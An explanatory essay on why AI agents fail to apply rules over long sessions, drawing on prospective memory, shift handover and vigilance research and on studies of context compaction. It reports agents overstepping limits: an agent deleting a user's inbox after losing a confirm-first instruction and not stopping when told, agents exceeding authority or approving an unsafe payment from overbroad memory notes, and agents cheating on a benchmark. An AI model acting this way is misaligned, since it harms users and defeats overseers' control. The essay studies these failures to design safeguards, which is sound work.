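Explicit rules work better than the agent's own judgment when a mistake is irreversible or when the agent lacks a fact it needs to judge well. A capable model may know that deleting invoices is usually dangerous, but it can't tell from the name `billing_archive` that the database has no backup or that the shop's owner wants to approve every deletion personally. A written rule supplies that information. Rules are also easier to test, because the team can check a log to see whether the agent asked before deleting,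 whereas reviewers can disagree about whether it used good judgment.

Better models should need fewer rules about things they can infer, such as indentation or the right number of comments. They still need to be told what the owner has decided and which databases have backups, unless they can look it up or ask. For the shop, that favours cutting "write clean code" and keeping DATA, even if removing either one leaves the score on a coding evaluation unchanged.

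## Prospective memory: remembering a rule when its moment comes

A rule like DATA can sit in an agent's context for two hundred steps before it first applies. The agent may be able to quote the rule whenever asked and still delete the table, because nobody asks when the deletion comes up. It needs what psychologists call prospective memory, the ability to remember to carry out an intention later without being asked. Retrospective memory is memory for facts and past events. Someone who has promised to pass a message to a colleague needs retrospective memory to know what the message was, and prospective memory to deliver it when the colleague walks in.

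An intention is event-based if something in the surroundings signals when to act, as a postbox does for someone carrying a letter. It is time-based if the person has to act at a certain time, such as taking a pill at three, and must remember to check the clock. Setting an alarm turns the pill into an event-based intention. In *Strategic reminder setting for time-based intentions*, participants who set reminders had fewer misses and fewer false alarms. An agent has no clock, so a rule such as "stop after an hour" depends on the harness to put the time in the context.

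### Watching for the moment or waiting for a cue

Most laboratory work follows a design that Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel introduced in 1990. Participants work on an ongoing task, such as memorising short lists of words, and have to press a key whenever they see a particular word, say "rake". After giving this instruction, the experimenter keeps them busy with something else before the task begins, so that they stop rehearsing it, and doesn't remind them. The score is the share of the word's appearances at which they press the key.

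Psychologists disagree about how people manage this. According to one theory, they have to keep watching for the word, which takes attention away from the lists. Rebekah Smith found in 2003 that holding an intention measurably slows the ongoing task, as this theory predicts. McDaniel and Einstein think that people sometimes watch but often don't, and that the word itself can bring the intention to mind, especially if the ongoing task makes them look at it anyway.

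Outside the laboratory, people often seem to remember an intention because a cue reminds them of it. Dismukes (2007), in *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings*, describes a diary study in which eight people recorded 69 intentions, with delays from 30 seconds to three weeks. None of them mentioned watching for the right moment. In about half of the successes, they remembered because they happened to notice something they hadn't planned to use as a cue. All eight had training in psychology and knew the theories. People also seem to watch less when they can rely on something else to remind them. In *Let it go*, participants whose reminders always worked reported more thoughts about the ongoing task than those without reminders.

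### How skilled pilots omit a step

*Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error* (2007) explains that airlines have written procedures for most of a flight, so researchers can readily see when a crew departs from them. Dismukes and colleagues at NASA sat in on flights, studied accident reports, and sampled a fifth of the reports that airline pilots had sent to a voluntary safety database over a year. In that sample, 75 reports clearly described a memory failure, and 74 of those were failures of prospective memory. Pilots report mistakes partly to gain immunity, so the ratio doesn't measure how often each kind of failure happens. But it makes sense that experts rarely forget how to do something they have done thousands of times.

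Experience doesn't fully protect pilots against forgetting a habitual step, because remembering it depends on its usual cue. One captain always lowered the landing gear of his private plane when the runway passed under the wing. On a rare straight-in approach that never happened, and he landed with the gear up. Postponing a step can also separate it from its cue. Crews at some airlines set the wing flaps right after the checklist for starting the engines, but if there is slush on the taxiway, they wait until they have crossed it. By then they have long finished the checklist that normally prompts them.

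A habitual action can also replace the intended one. If a crew has always turned to a heading of 300 degrees after take-off, and the controller asks for 330 one day, the crew may set 300 without noticing.

Interruptions are common in the cockpit before departure, and pilots often go on to the next task afterwards instead of finishing the interrupted one. Dismukes and Rahul Dodhia reproduced this with blocks of exam-style questions. Sometimes a new block suddenly replaced the one a participant was working on, and the participant had to remember to return to the old block afterwards. They did so only 48 percent of the time. A four-second message at the start of the interruption, asking them to remember, raised this to 65 percent, but so did four seconds of blank screen. A pause of 8 to 12 seconds after the interruption raised it to 88 percent. In a second experiment, adding the words "End of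 interruption" to the loading screen raised the rate of return from 52 to 88 percent.

Those words signaled to participants that the moment had come, without mentioning the unfinished block, and they worked better than an explicit request made too early.

Another remedy is to rely less on memory. Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi conclude that the key to fewer omissions is to design procedures with fewer simultaneous tasks and fewer steps to remember for later. A specification writer could apply this by asking the agent to write a changelog entry with each code change instead of at the end of the session.

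### What makes a good reminder

*Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders* (Reason, 2002) starts with the steps people are most likely to skip. At a photocopier, people most often forget to remove the last original from under the lid. The job seems finished because the copies are already in the tray. The lid hides the original, and there is no next page to put in its place.

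Reason proposes five criteria for a good reminder. It should be conspicuous enough to catch attention at the critical time, and contiguous, meaning close to the step in time and place. It should give the context (when and where to act) and the content (what to do). It should also let people count the steps so they can check off those they have done. Ten psychologists rated students' memory aids against these criteria, and the aids that students used most tended to score highest, although the most used aids aren't necessarily the ones that work best. Research summarised in *What influences the selection of contextual cues when starting a new routine* supports some of the criteria more directly. Plans that name both a cue and a task work best, and a cue that appears at the right time is more reliable than one that is always visible.

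A line in a rules file such as "Run the tests before you finish" is always visible and gives the content and, loosely, the context, but by step 200 it is far from the point where the agent must act on it. If the harness inserted "two files have changed since the last test run" just before a commit, that reminder would come closer to meeting Reason's criteria. Whether it would also make the agent more likely to run the tests depends on whether agents fail the way people do.

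### Rules that compete with a second task

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, adapted the laboratory design to language models. The intention to remember was one of 90 formatting rules that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. Each rule came with a small writing task. Mittal added a second task, which was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one to five maths problems, or a news article to summarise. Three models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B) answered over 8,000 prompts in total.

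Without a second task, the models followed 86 to 89 percent of the rules. Every added task lowered compliance, by 2 to 21 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and by 1 to 20 in its main table. Compliance fell most for rules that applied at the end of the answer. With one maths problem added, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points in DeepSeek and by 17 in each of the other models. Compliance with prohibitions barely changed, and the largest drop was 11 points, when DeepSeek was told not to use commas. Each type of rule had only six examples, so the individual figures are rough.

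Mittal's explanation is that a model can apply a ban on commas at every word, but has to produce a closing phrase at one particular point, hundreds of tokens into the answer. This fits the research on people, but some of these failures may not be forgetting. One prompt asked for a rap song that finishes with "Peace!" and no further words, and then for a summary of a news article. The model ended its song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary below it, which counted as a failure. It may well have interpreted the rule as applying only to the song, as many people would. Of the 187 failures Mittal inspected, 44 had the required ending in the middle of the answer.

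A second version of the prompts put the rule under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and closed with a reminder to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90 and 100 percent, but these prompts also left out the original writing task, so the model had less to do and little reason to doubt what the rule covered. A smaller experiment, with one to five rules at a time, compared otherwise identical prompts with and without the closing reminder. The reminder raised compliance by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, so on its own it probably explains only a small part of the recovery.

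The rules also had a cost for the other task, much like the slowing that Smith measured in people. Accuracy on a single maths problem fell by 3 to 11 points when the prompt included a formatting rule. (The abstract's much larger drop for o4-mini, from 93 to 27 percent, compares one problem without a rule to three problems with one.)

### Prohibitions over 25 turns

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, reports nearly the opposite about prohibitions. In 4,416 trials, 12 models investigated a simulated server fault. At turn 2, the agent read a policy file with three requirements and five prohibitions, all about formatting. Between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

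Only four of the models have separate records for each rule. The table shows their compliance at turns 5 and 25 in ordinary sessions. Each figure is based on 30 trials.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
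| End with "[AUDIT-OK]" | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% | 100% → 100% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

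Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points had fallen to 33 percent by turn 16, while every report still included the incident number. Gemma broke no rule in any of its ordinary sessions. The reason is unknown, but Gemma's results show that a prohibition doesn't have to weaken as a session gets longer.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments disagree less than their summaries suggest. Most of the decay in Gamage's data comes from the ban on bullet points and, in Mistral, the ban on code blocks. Gamage's ban on "however" closely resembles Mittal's banned words, and this kind of ban held in both experiments. Compliance with the rule about the end of the answer was also weak in both, at least in Qwen and Nemotron.

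The bans that failed were on things a model would normally put in a technical report, so Gamage's models had to suppress a habit, like the crew that sets 300 degrees instead of 330. Mittal tested rules requiring an exact number of bullet points, not a ban on them, and models often broke those rules when they also had a maths problem to solve.

The studies also differ in session length. Mittal's models had the rule and the task in one prompt and gave one answer. Gamage's agents read the rules once and then produced up to 23 more turns of their own text. Each answer that includes the incident number gives the agent an example to copy in the next one. Following a ban on bullet points leaves no such example, but if the agent breaks the ban at turn 10, the bullet point is still in the context at turn 16.

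Gamage acknowledges this possibility but favours dilution by the growing context, partly because some models broke requirements early in the session. But an agent at turn 5 has few earlier answers to copy. Nemotron included the incident number in 37 percent of reports at turn 5 and in all of them at turn 25, a rise that copying would explain and dilution would not. Copying can't explain everything either, since McMillan's coding agents left out a required comment more often as sessions went on, even with their own earlier comments in view. It would help to run a test Gamage suggests, in which the agent is given an artificial history without any violations and then asked for the report at a late turn.

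Neither experiment tested a safety rule. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as a ban on disclosing internal server names, but leaves the comparison to later work. Models could follow safety rules more reliably than formatting rules because they are trained against some dangerous actions. But a safety rule could also be easier to miss if it rarely applies. A model may have only one chance in a session to delete a production table, whereas it could use a bullet point on every line of a report.

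For that reason, the distinction between prohibitions and requirements may not be the most useful one. "Never delete production data without asking" and "ask before deleting production data" are the same rule, and the agent has to recognise the same moment to follow either version. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every few turns, before compliance usually drops, but did not test this in any of the experimental conditions. Repetition would at least put a rule closer to the moment it applies, without anyone having to predict that moment.

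### Reminding too much

A test of prospective memory also needs cases where the right response is to do nothing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed the 1,265 tasks in *TriggerBench* with this in mind. In a typical task, the user mentions early on that a cello is in the trunk of the taxi, talks about other things, and then writes "I've arrived". The model should remind the user about the cello without being asked.

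In a second version, the user's last message also contains an unrelated request. In a third, the risk has passed by the time the user arrives (for instance, the cello is already out of the trunk), so the model should stay silent. The last two columns below contain the results of applying the signal detection formulas to the first version (hits) and the third (false alarms). These results are approximate because only three of the five task categories have a third version.

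| Model | Reminded | Reminded despite another request | Stayed silent when the risk was gone | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% | 1.3 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 77% | 1.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 90% | 65% | 43% | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98% | 92% | 44% | 1.9 | −1.1 |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning had a much higher hit rate than GPT-4.1, but it also gave more needless reminders, and its sensitivity was no higher. Reasoning raised the hit rate without adding needless reminders, but GPT-5.2 with high reasoning still gave one in 56 percent of the cases where the risk had gone.

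The same dialogues also show that prospective memory differs from recall on request. When Zhang and colleagues added a direct question, such as where the cello was, GPT-4o answered correctly at least 98 percent of the time, even with 100,000 tokens of context. Its rate of unprompted reminders was over 90 percent when the dialogue contained only the two relevant exchanges, but fell to under 40 percent at 100,000 tokens. Even if an agent states a rule perfectly when asked, its answer may therefore tell a team little about whether it will apply the rule unprompted.

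These users only mentioned a fact, whereas an agent specification states its rules outright, which helps a great deal. In the category with the cello, GPT-4.1 gave the reminder 57 percent of the time when the user had only mentioned the situation, and every time when the user had asked for a heads-up. With 40,000 tokens of context, the explicit request still raised the rate from 31 to 81 percent. But the rate fell to 41 percent when the final message also contained another request, and an agent in the middle of a job nearly always has another request to handle.

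One category stayed at around 90 percent even with 100,000 tokens. In its tasks, the user set rules such as doing one thing only after another, and the message that should trigger the reminder usually repeated words from the rule. In the other categories that Zhang and colleagues checked for shared words, the message and the rule had almost no words in common. This suggests another reason to name the databases in DATA. If the rule names `shop_live`, a command that deletes rows from it will usually repeat that name, whereas `DELETE FROM orders` shares no words with a rule about "irreversible actions".

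## Rules lost at handover: shift changes and context summaries

Naming `shop_live` in DATA helps only while DATA is still in the context. In a long session the harness eventually compacts the history, and the summary that replaces it may omit the rule. The agent is then more like a night-shift worker who was never told the rule than a person who has forgotten it. A person who forgets to pass on a message usually still has it in memory, and seeing the colleague it was meant for can bring it back, but no cue can bring back a rule that compaction has removed.

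A better cue can help someone who forgets, but a new shift needs a better handover, which is the transfer of information and responsibility from the people leaving to the people taking over.

### What the night shift on Piper Alpha knew

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. During the day, a maintenance crew had removed a relief valve from a standby pump's pipework for testing. SPE's *Process Safety* reports that the valve was still off when the day shift ended at 18:00, and that only a loosely fitted metal disc closed the pipe. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2005) reports that the crew told the shift supervisor not to use the pump, but that nobody told the next shift's operators.

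Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains that the night shift knew the pump was out of service for maintenance but believed the work hadn't started. When the other pump stopped and wouldn't restart, they found an unused work permit for the standby pump. They didn't know about a second, suspended permit for the valve. They reconnected the motor and started the pump. Little physical evidence survived, but according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, the public inquiry concluded that the first explosion most likely came from a leak of as little as 30 kg of condensate, a flammable liquid, at the disc.

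So the night shift had a coherent, mostly correct picture and no sign that anything was missing. An agent that reads a good summary of its own progress can be in the same position.

Handovers remained a problem after the inquiry. The UK regulator, HSE, studied them at 16 offshore companies, and the Energy Institute reports that some of the companies had never defined what information the incoming shift needed. Wilkinson and Lardner write in *Pass It On! Revisiting Shift Handover After Buncefield* that failures in shift communication continue to contribute to major industrial accidents.

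### A structured handover in hospitals

Hospitals have tested whether a fixed format helps at handover. Starmer and colleagues (2014, *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*) introduced a format called I-PASS among junior doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals, and compared 10,740 admissions from before and after. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

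Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable harm hardly changed (from 3.0 to 2.8), which is what we'd expect if better handovers caused the improvement. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4, so the improvement didn't come from longer conversations.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old handovers, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals studied. The doctors received training and feedback along with the format, so the improvement can't all be credited to the format. Still, a fixed slot has an obvious advantage over a free summary, because a reader can see when a slot is empty.

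### How a harness compacts a session

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenCode, an open-source harness, replaces a long conversation with a summary. After each of the model's turns, the harness compares the number of tokens in use with a limit, which most harnesses set at 90 to 95 percent of the context window. When the limit is reached, the harness prompts the model to summarise the conversation, discards the history, and starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

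The request for a summary lists six kinds of information, including finished work, files in progress and next steps. The fifth item combines constraints that should persist with user requests and preferences. At the next compaction, the model summarises a history that begins with the previous summary, so a rule missing from the first summary will also be missing from the second unless something restates it.

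A rule in the system prompt survives compaction, but a rule in the user's first message survives only if the model copies it into each summary. A rules file also survives if the harness reloads it after every compaction.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, reported a loss of this kind. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Yue had told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer running it. She called it a "rookie mistake" because she had tried the agent on a small test inbox and then used it on her real one. By her account, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. The test inbox presumably never filled the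 context, so the trial couldn't have revealed the fault.

Compaction may not be the whole explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but hadn't worked out whether she had missed one. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also records that Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop. A lost rule explains why the agent didn't ask, but not why she had to repeat these new commands.

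### Obeying a rule until the summary omits it

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the effect of compaction on rules in simulated office work. Early in each session, the agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some routine work, a user asked for what the rule forbade, and a program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. Seven models each did nine such tasks three times in each of seven conditions, giving 189 episodes per condition and 1,323 in all.

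With the full history in context, no agent broke its rule. After a single compaction, agents broke it in 30 percent of episodes. The rate was 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, so these rates are probably higher than they would be with a looser one. When the limit shrank from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent.

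For 81 compacted episodes, Chen also had three language models judge by majority vote whether the rule had survived. Agents committed no violations in the 18 episodes where it had, and violated it in 40 percent of the 63 where it hadn't. Agents that had never received a rule did the forbidden thing 47 percent of the time. The 40 and 47 percent figures come from different mixes of models, but they are close, as we would expect if an agent that loses a rule is like a new shift that was never told it. If some trace of the rule had remained, agents that had once read it should have done clearly better.

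The length of the session doesn't explain the result either. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. It did so 60 percent of the time with a summary that omitted the rule, and never once Chen put the rule back into the same summary. (A rule can also lose force while it is still in context, as Gamage found, but that is a different failure.)

In the next test, one model wrote the summary and another continued from it. The table shows the share of episodes with a violation on the five organisation-specific tasks, with 15 episodes per cell.

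| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek continued | GLM continued | Claude continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked the safest of the three agents when it worked from its own summaries, but it lost that advantage with other models' summaries. Chen concludes that violations depend on the model that writes the summary, not on the agent. The top row doesn't quite support that, since the same summariser led to violation rates of 93 percent with one agent and 33 percent with another. But a good summary helped every agent, much as a good handover helps both careful and careless shifts.

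In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed the limits on an agent's authority from shortened task histories. In one task, an agent has to prepare to roll back a faulty software release and wait for the release owner's approval. The shortened history kept the goal and the version to return to, but left out the approval requirement. In every task, the agent could still proceed in a way it was allowed to. Across ten tasks and five models, agents overstepped their authority in 62 percent of 250 runs without the limits and in none of 250 runs with them.

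For four tasks with high violation rates, Ying and colleagues also tested summaries that kept the limits. Agents never overstepped with these summaries, compared with 87 percent of runs when the summary left the limits out, so shortening the history did no harm by itself. Because the researchers chose what to delete, these figures measure how much losing a limit matters, not how often summaries lose one. Agents can still overstep when the limits are visible. In another part of the study, with six different tasks, they did so in 9 percent of runs where an unauthorised action was available.

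### Which rules summaries leave out

Salle and colleagues measured how often rules disappear in ordinary long runs. Agents had to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The first message gave them three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted an average of 1.93.

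Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three rules from 80 percent of its summaries, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of half a rule per summary and never all three. In the runs with the lowest token limit, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times and Opus only 5, so most late summaries come from models that omit more rules from the start. This difference probably makes the average decline look steeper than it is for any one model.

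The loss of rules doesn't explain why agents cheated in these runs, since Salle and colleagues found that cheating began before the first compaction. The loss wouldn't show up in a benchmark score either. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted early or late, because they could recover most of what they needed by rereading their own files, none of which contained the anti-cheating rules.

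Real users' instructions show the same pattern. In 44 coding sessions between people and agents, the researchers identified 269 instructions that still applied when the harness compacted the history. The next summary omitted 6.2 percent of those describing a feature to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. Unlike a half-built feature, an instruction such as "don't touch the tax tables" leaves no trace in the code.

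Overall, 81 percent of these instructions survived. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wang and colleagues in which only about 17 percent of constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived. Wang's study mostly used open-weight models and artificially shortened their histories, so nobody can give a general rate of loss yet.

The effect of losing a rule depends on what the agent would do without it. In Chen's experiment, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, and by only 6 for general safety norms. Models often refuse to reveal a customer's social security number whether or not a rule forbids it, but they can't guess that purchases over 100 dollars need approval. A ban on deleting production tables, the norm closest to DATA, fell in between, with violations in 3 of 21 episodes.

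### Permissions that outlive their purpose

A handover can also pass on too much. Many agents keep notes that later sessions load. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a permission in such a note. An agent doing a small chore, such as deleting a scratch file, asked for confirmation, and the user told it to go ahead without checking. The agent then wrote a note for future sessions.

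Across five Claude models, 69 to 94 percent of the notes recorded this as a standing rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a new session, a user asked the agent to apply a payment configuration that would send about 1.2 million dollars to an unverified account. The agent raised the problem in all ten trials without the note, but applied the configuration in all ten trials with it.

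Across 300 such high-stakes scenarios, the rate of unsafe actions with the notes rose from under 1 percent to between 66 and 81 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the type of task, and to between 35 and 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The system prompt told the agents throughout to be careful with irreversible actions, but this general reminder was mostly ineffective when they had the notes. Claude Fable 5 acted unsafely only about 5 percent of the time with its notes. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke this failure, so the rates don't show how common it is in practice.

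When Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 received the original conversation instead of their note on it, they acted unsafely less often in every comparison. The conversation still shows that the permission was about a scratch file. Narrower wording alone isn't enough, since notes that judges rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15 percent of its notes, but its notes also made it less careful.

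### A handover note for an agent

Chen's remedy is pinning, in which the harness keeps the rules out of compaction and reinserts them word for word afterwards. Pinning brought violations back to zero in all seven models and took about 47 tokens. It also worked when the relevant rule was one of 16. Agents with pinned rules completed 99 percent of permitted actions, compared with 90 percent for agents with the rule in their full history, so the drop in violations didn't come from agents avoiding permitted actions.

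Pinning covers only the rules, however, and the night shift on Piper Alpha also needed to know about a job that someone had left half done. For the agent that maintains the online shop, a fuller handover could look like this:

> RULES, copied by the harness: DATA: Ask the user before any command that deletes or overwrites rows in `shop_live` or `billing_archive`.
>
> PERMISSIONS: On 3 December the user allowed one deletion, of 14 test orders in `shop_live`. That deletion is done, and the permission has ended.
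>
> UNFINISHED: The new `orders` table has only half of the old rows. The old table is still the only complete copy.
>
> WAITING: The user hasn't answered the question about deleting invoices from 2019.
>
> NEXT: Copy the remaining rows, then compare the row counts.

The harness fills in the first part because models often leave rules out of summaries, even when told to include them. When a user gives an instruction halfway through a session, the harness first has to recognise it as a rule. The user can avoid that problem by putting the instruction in a rules file that the harness reloads.

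The second part records each permission's date, what it covers and when it ends. Liang and colleagues similarly suggest that notes record the task, the occasion and who gave permission. They also propose that the harness ask the user before the agent relies on a remembered preference to authorize an irreversible action, which seems wise given how little narrow wording helped. The third part lists facts that make an ordinary next step dangerous, like the missing valve. For example, an agent that knows only that the new table exists might reasonably delete the old one. Of the parts of this note, these experiments tested only the pinned rules.

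I-PASS ends with the receiver repeating the main points, and an agent could do the same before its first action. But an agent that never received DATA would confidently repeat an incomplete list, so the harness has to compare the list with the original rules. It can do this exactly if it keeps the rules in a file.

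## Vigilance decrement and long contexts

Pinning keeps a rule in the context, but the context still grows around it. An agent late in a long session may resemble a guard late in a night shift, who has watched the same screens for hours and is less likely to notice an intruder. Psychologists call the guard's problem the vigilance decrement, a decline in the detection of rare signals the longer someone keeps watch.

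### The clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, they missed more signals the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth carried out in the laboratory.

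Mackworth published the results in 1948. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a test in which a six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step per second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal.

In Mackworth's experiments, detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored it completely. One group got a telephone call after an hour urging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Another group was told on a second display that an aircraft had entered a danger zone and that they should expect more signals, but this made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, Klein and Feltmate (2025) count the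 call as an interruption and report that urging people to be attentive had no effect. On that reading, detection rose because of the interruption rather than the message.

### Why people miss more signals

One explanation is that watching uses up a limited mental resource. People rate the workload of vigilance tasks near the top of a standard scale, and in one study cited in the National Research Council's chapter, reported fatigue rose by 120 percent in 40 minutes.

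Another explanation is that people get bored and think about something else. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, summarise recent experiments in which people's minds wandered more as their performance fell, and in which interest and motivation weakened both trends. The effect of interest is hard to explain if watching simply uses up a resource.

The third explanation is that people change their criterion for reporting a signal. They start a watch expecting too many signals and, as signals prove rare, demand more evidence before reporting one. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that supports this account. In it, the number of reports gradually fell towards the number of real signals. This is the same probability matching that may explain how clinicians respond to alerts.

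Suppose a watcher detects 93.3 percent of signals at the start of a watch and 84.1 percent at the end. Comparing the false alarm rates at those two times shows whether the watcher became worse at telling signals from noise or more reluctant to report a signal.

| | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 93.3% | 6.7% | 3.0 | 0 |
| End, if only the criterion changed | 84.1% | 2.3% | 3.0 | +0.5 |
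| End, if only sensitivity changed | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2.0 | 0 |

Many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a stricter criterion then looks the same as a loss of sensitivity, because the false-alarm rate is already too low to fall further. If the watcher makes no false alarms in 50 chances at the start of the watch and none in 50 at the end, a common correction counts each zero as half a false alarm, a rate of 1 in 100, which gives $z = -2.33$ both times. The same drop in hits now gives a $d'$ of 3.83 at the start and 3.33 at the end. Sensitivity appears to fall by half a unit, even if the watcher has only become more cautious.

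This problem casts doubt on much of the older evidence, including a 1995 review by See and colleagues that found falling sensitivity in most of 138 experimental conditions. Thomson and colleagues, whose experiment Klein and Feltmate describe, avoided the problem by including lures. Participants had to respond to words for four-legged creatures. Most of the other words named objects, but a few were lures that named creatures without four legs, and these drew enough false alarms to measure. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers pooled all the responses. It didn't fall when they compared only targets and lures, though the criterion still became stricter.

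Newer studies fit curves to people's responses to weak and strong signals, which lets researchers also estimate lapses, when someone isn't attending at all. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found that 99 young adults adopted a stricter criterion, lapsed more often and became less sensitive. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, tested 356 people at a fast pace with visual noise, conditions meant to provoke a loss of sensitivity. They found decisive evidence that the criterion became stricter and lapses increased, and decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. They also reanalysed data from an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model.

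Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, had people answer on every trial, so that a missing response couldn't be counted as a "no". The criterion rose across blocks of about five minutes, with no detectable change in sensitivity.

Caution and lapses now have the strongest support as causes of the vigilance decrement, but some evidence still points to a loss of sensitivity. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, measured sensitivity fell substantially over 18 minutes, and fell less among people who received feedback on their performance. However, the study used an abbreviated task, and Thomson and colleagues distrust such tasks. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that depend on the task.

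### Recall in long contexts

The proposed parallel in language models is that they use information less reliably as their context grows. Eliav's paper summarises the two studies that popularised this idea. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) tested six model families and found that they retrieved information best from the beginning or end of a text and worst from the middle. *Context Rot* (Hong et al., 2025) tested 18 commercial models on inputs of 10,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that none retrieved information reliably across its full advertised context window.

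In a second experiment, Eliav tested five newer models on the Book of Veyra, an invented reference work describing 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures. No model could have seen it in training. Eliav gave the models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it, in four formats with identical facts, and asked for details such as the name of a particular system's star. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98 percent of the questions correctly in every format. Beyond that, results depended on the model and the format.

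| Model and length of text | Recall in worst format | Recall in best format | Declined to judge a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 38% | 87% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 85% | 97% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 67% | 87% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256,000 tokens | 90% | 95% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 tokens | 93% | 100% | 25% |

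No format was best in every test. Haiku's 38 percent recall came with plain lines of text, but the same format gave Sonnet 5 its best result at 512,000 tokens. Each recall figure rests on 20 questions asked three times, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. A coding session of 200 tool calls, at around 300,000 tokens, would be in the range where Sonnet 5's recall had begun to fall.

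The last column comes from questions with a false premise, such as whether a star is 500 thousand kilometres wide when the text says 412 thousand. Models rarely agreed with the falsehood, but as the text grew, they more often said they had too little information to answer. Such refusals also account for some of the fall in recall. In one format, they made up three quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers at 512,000 tokens.

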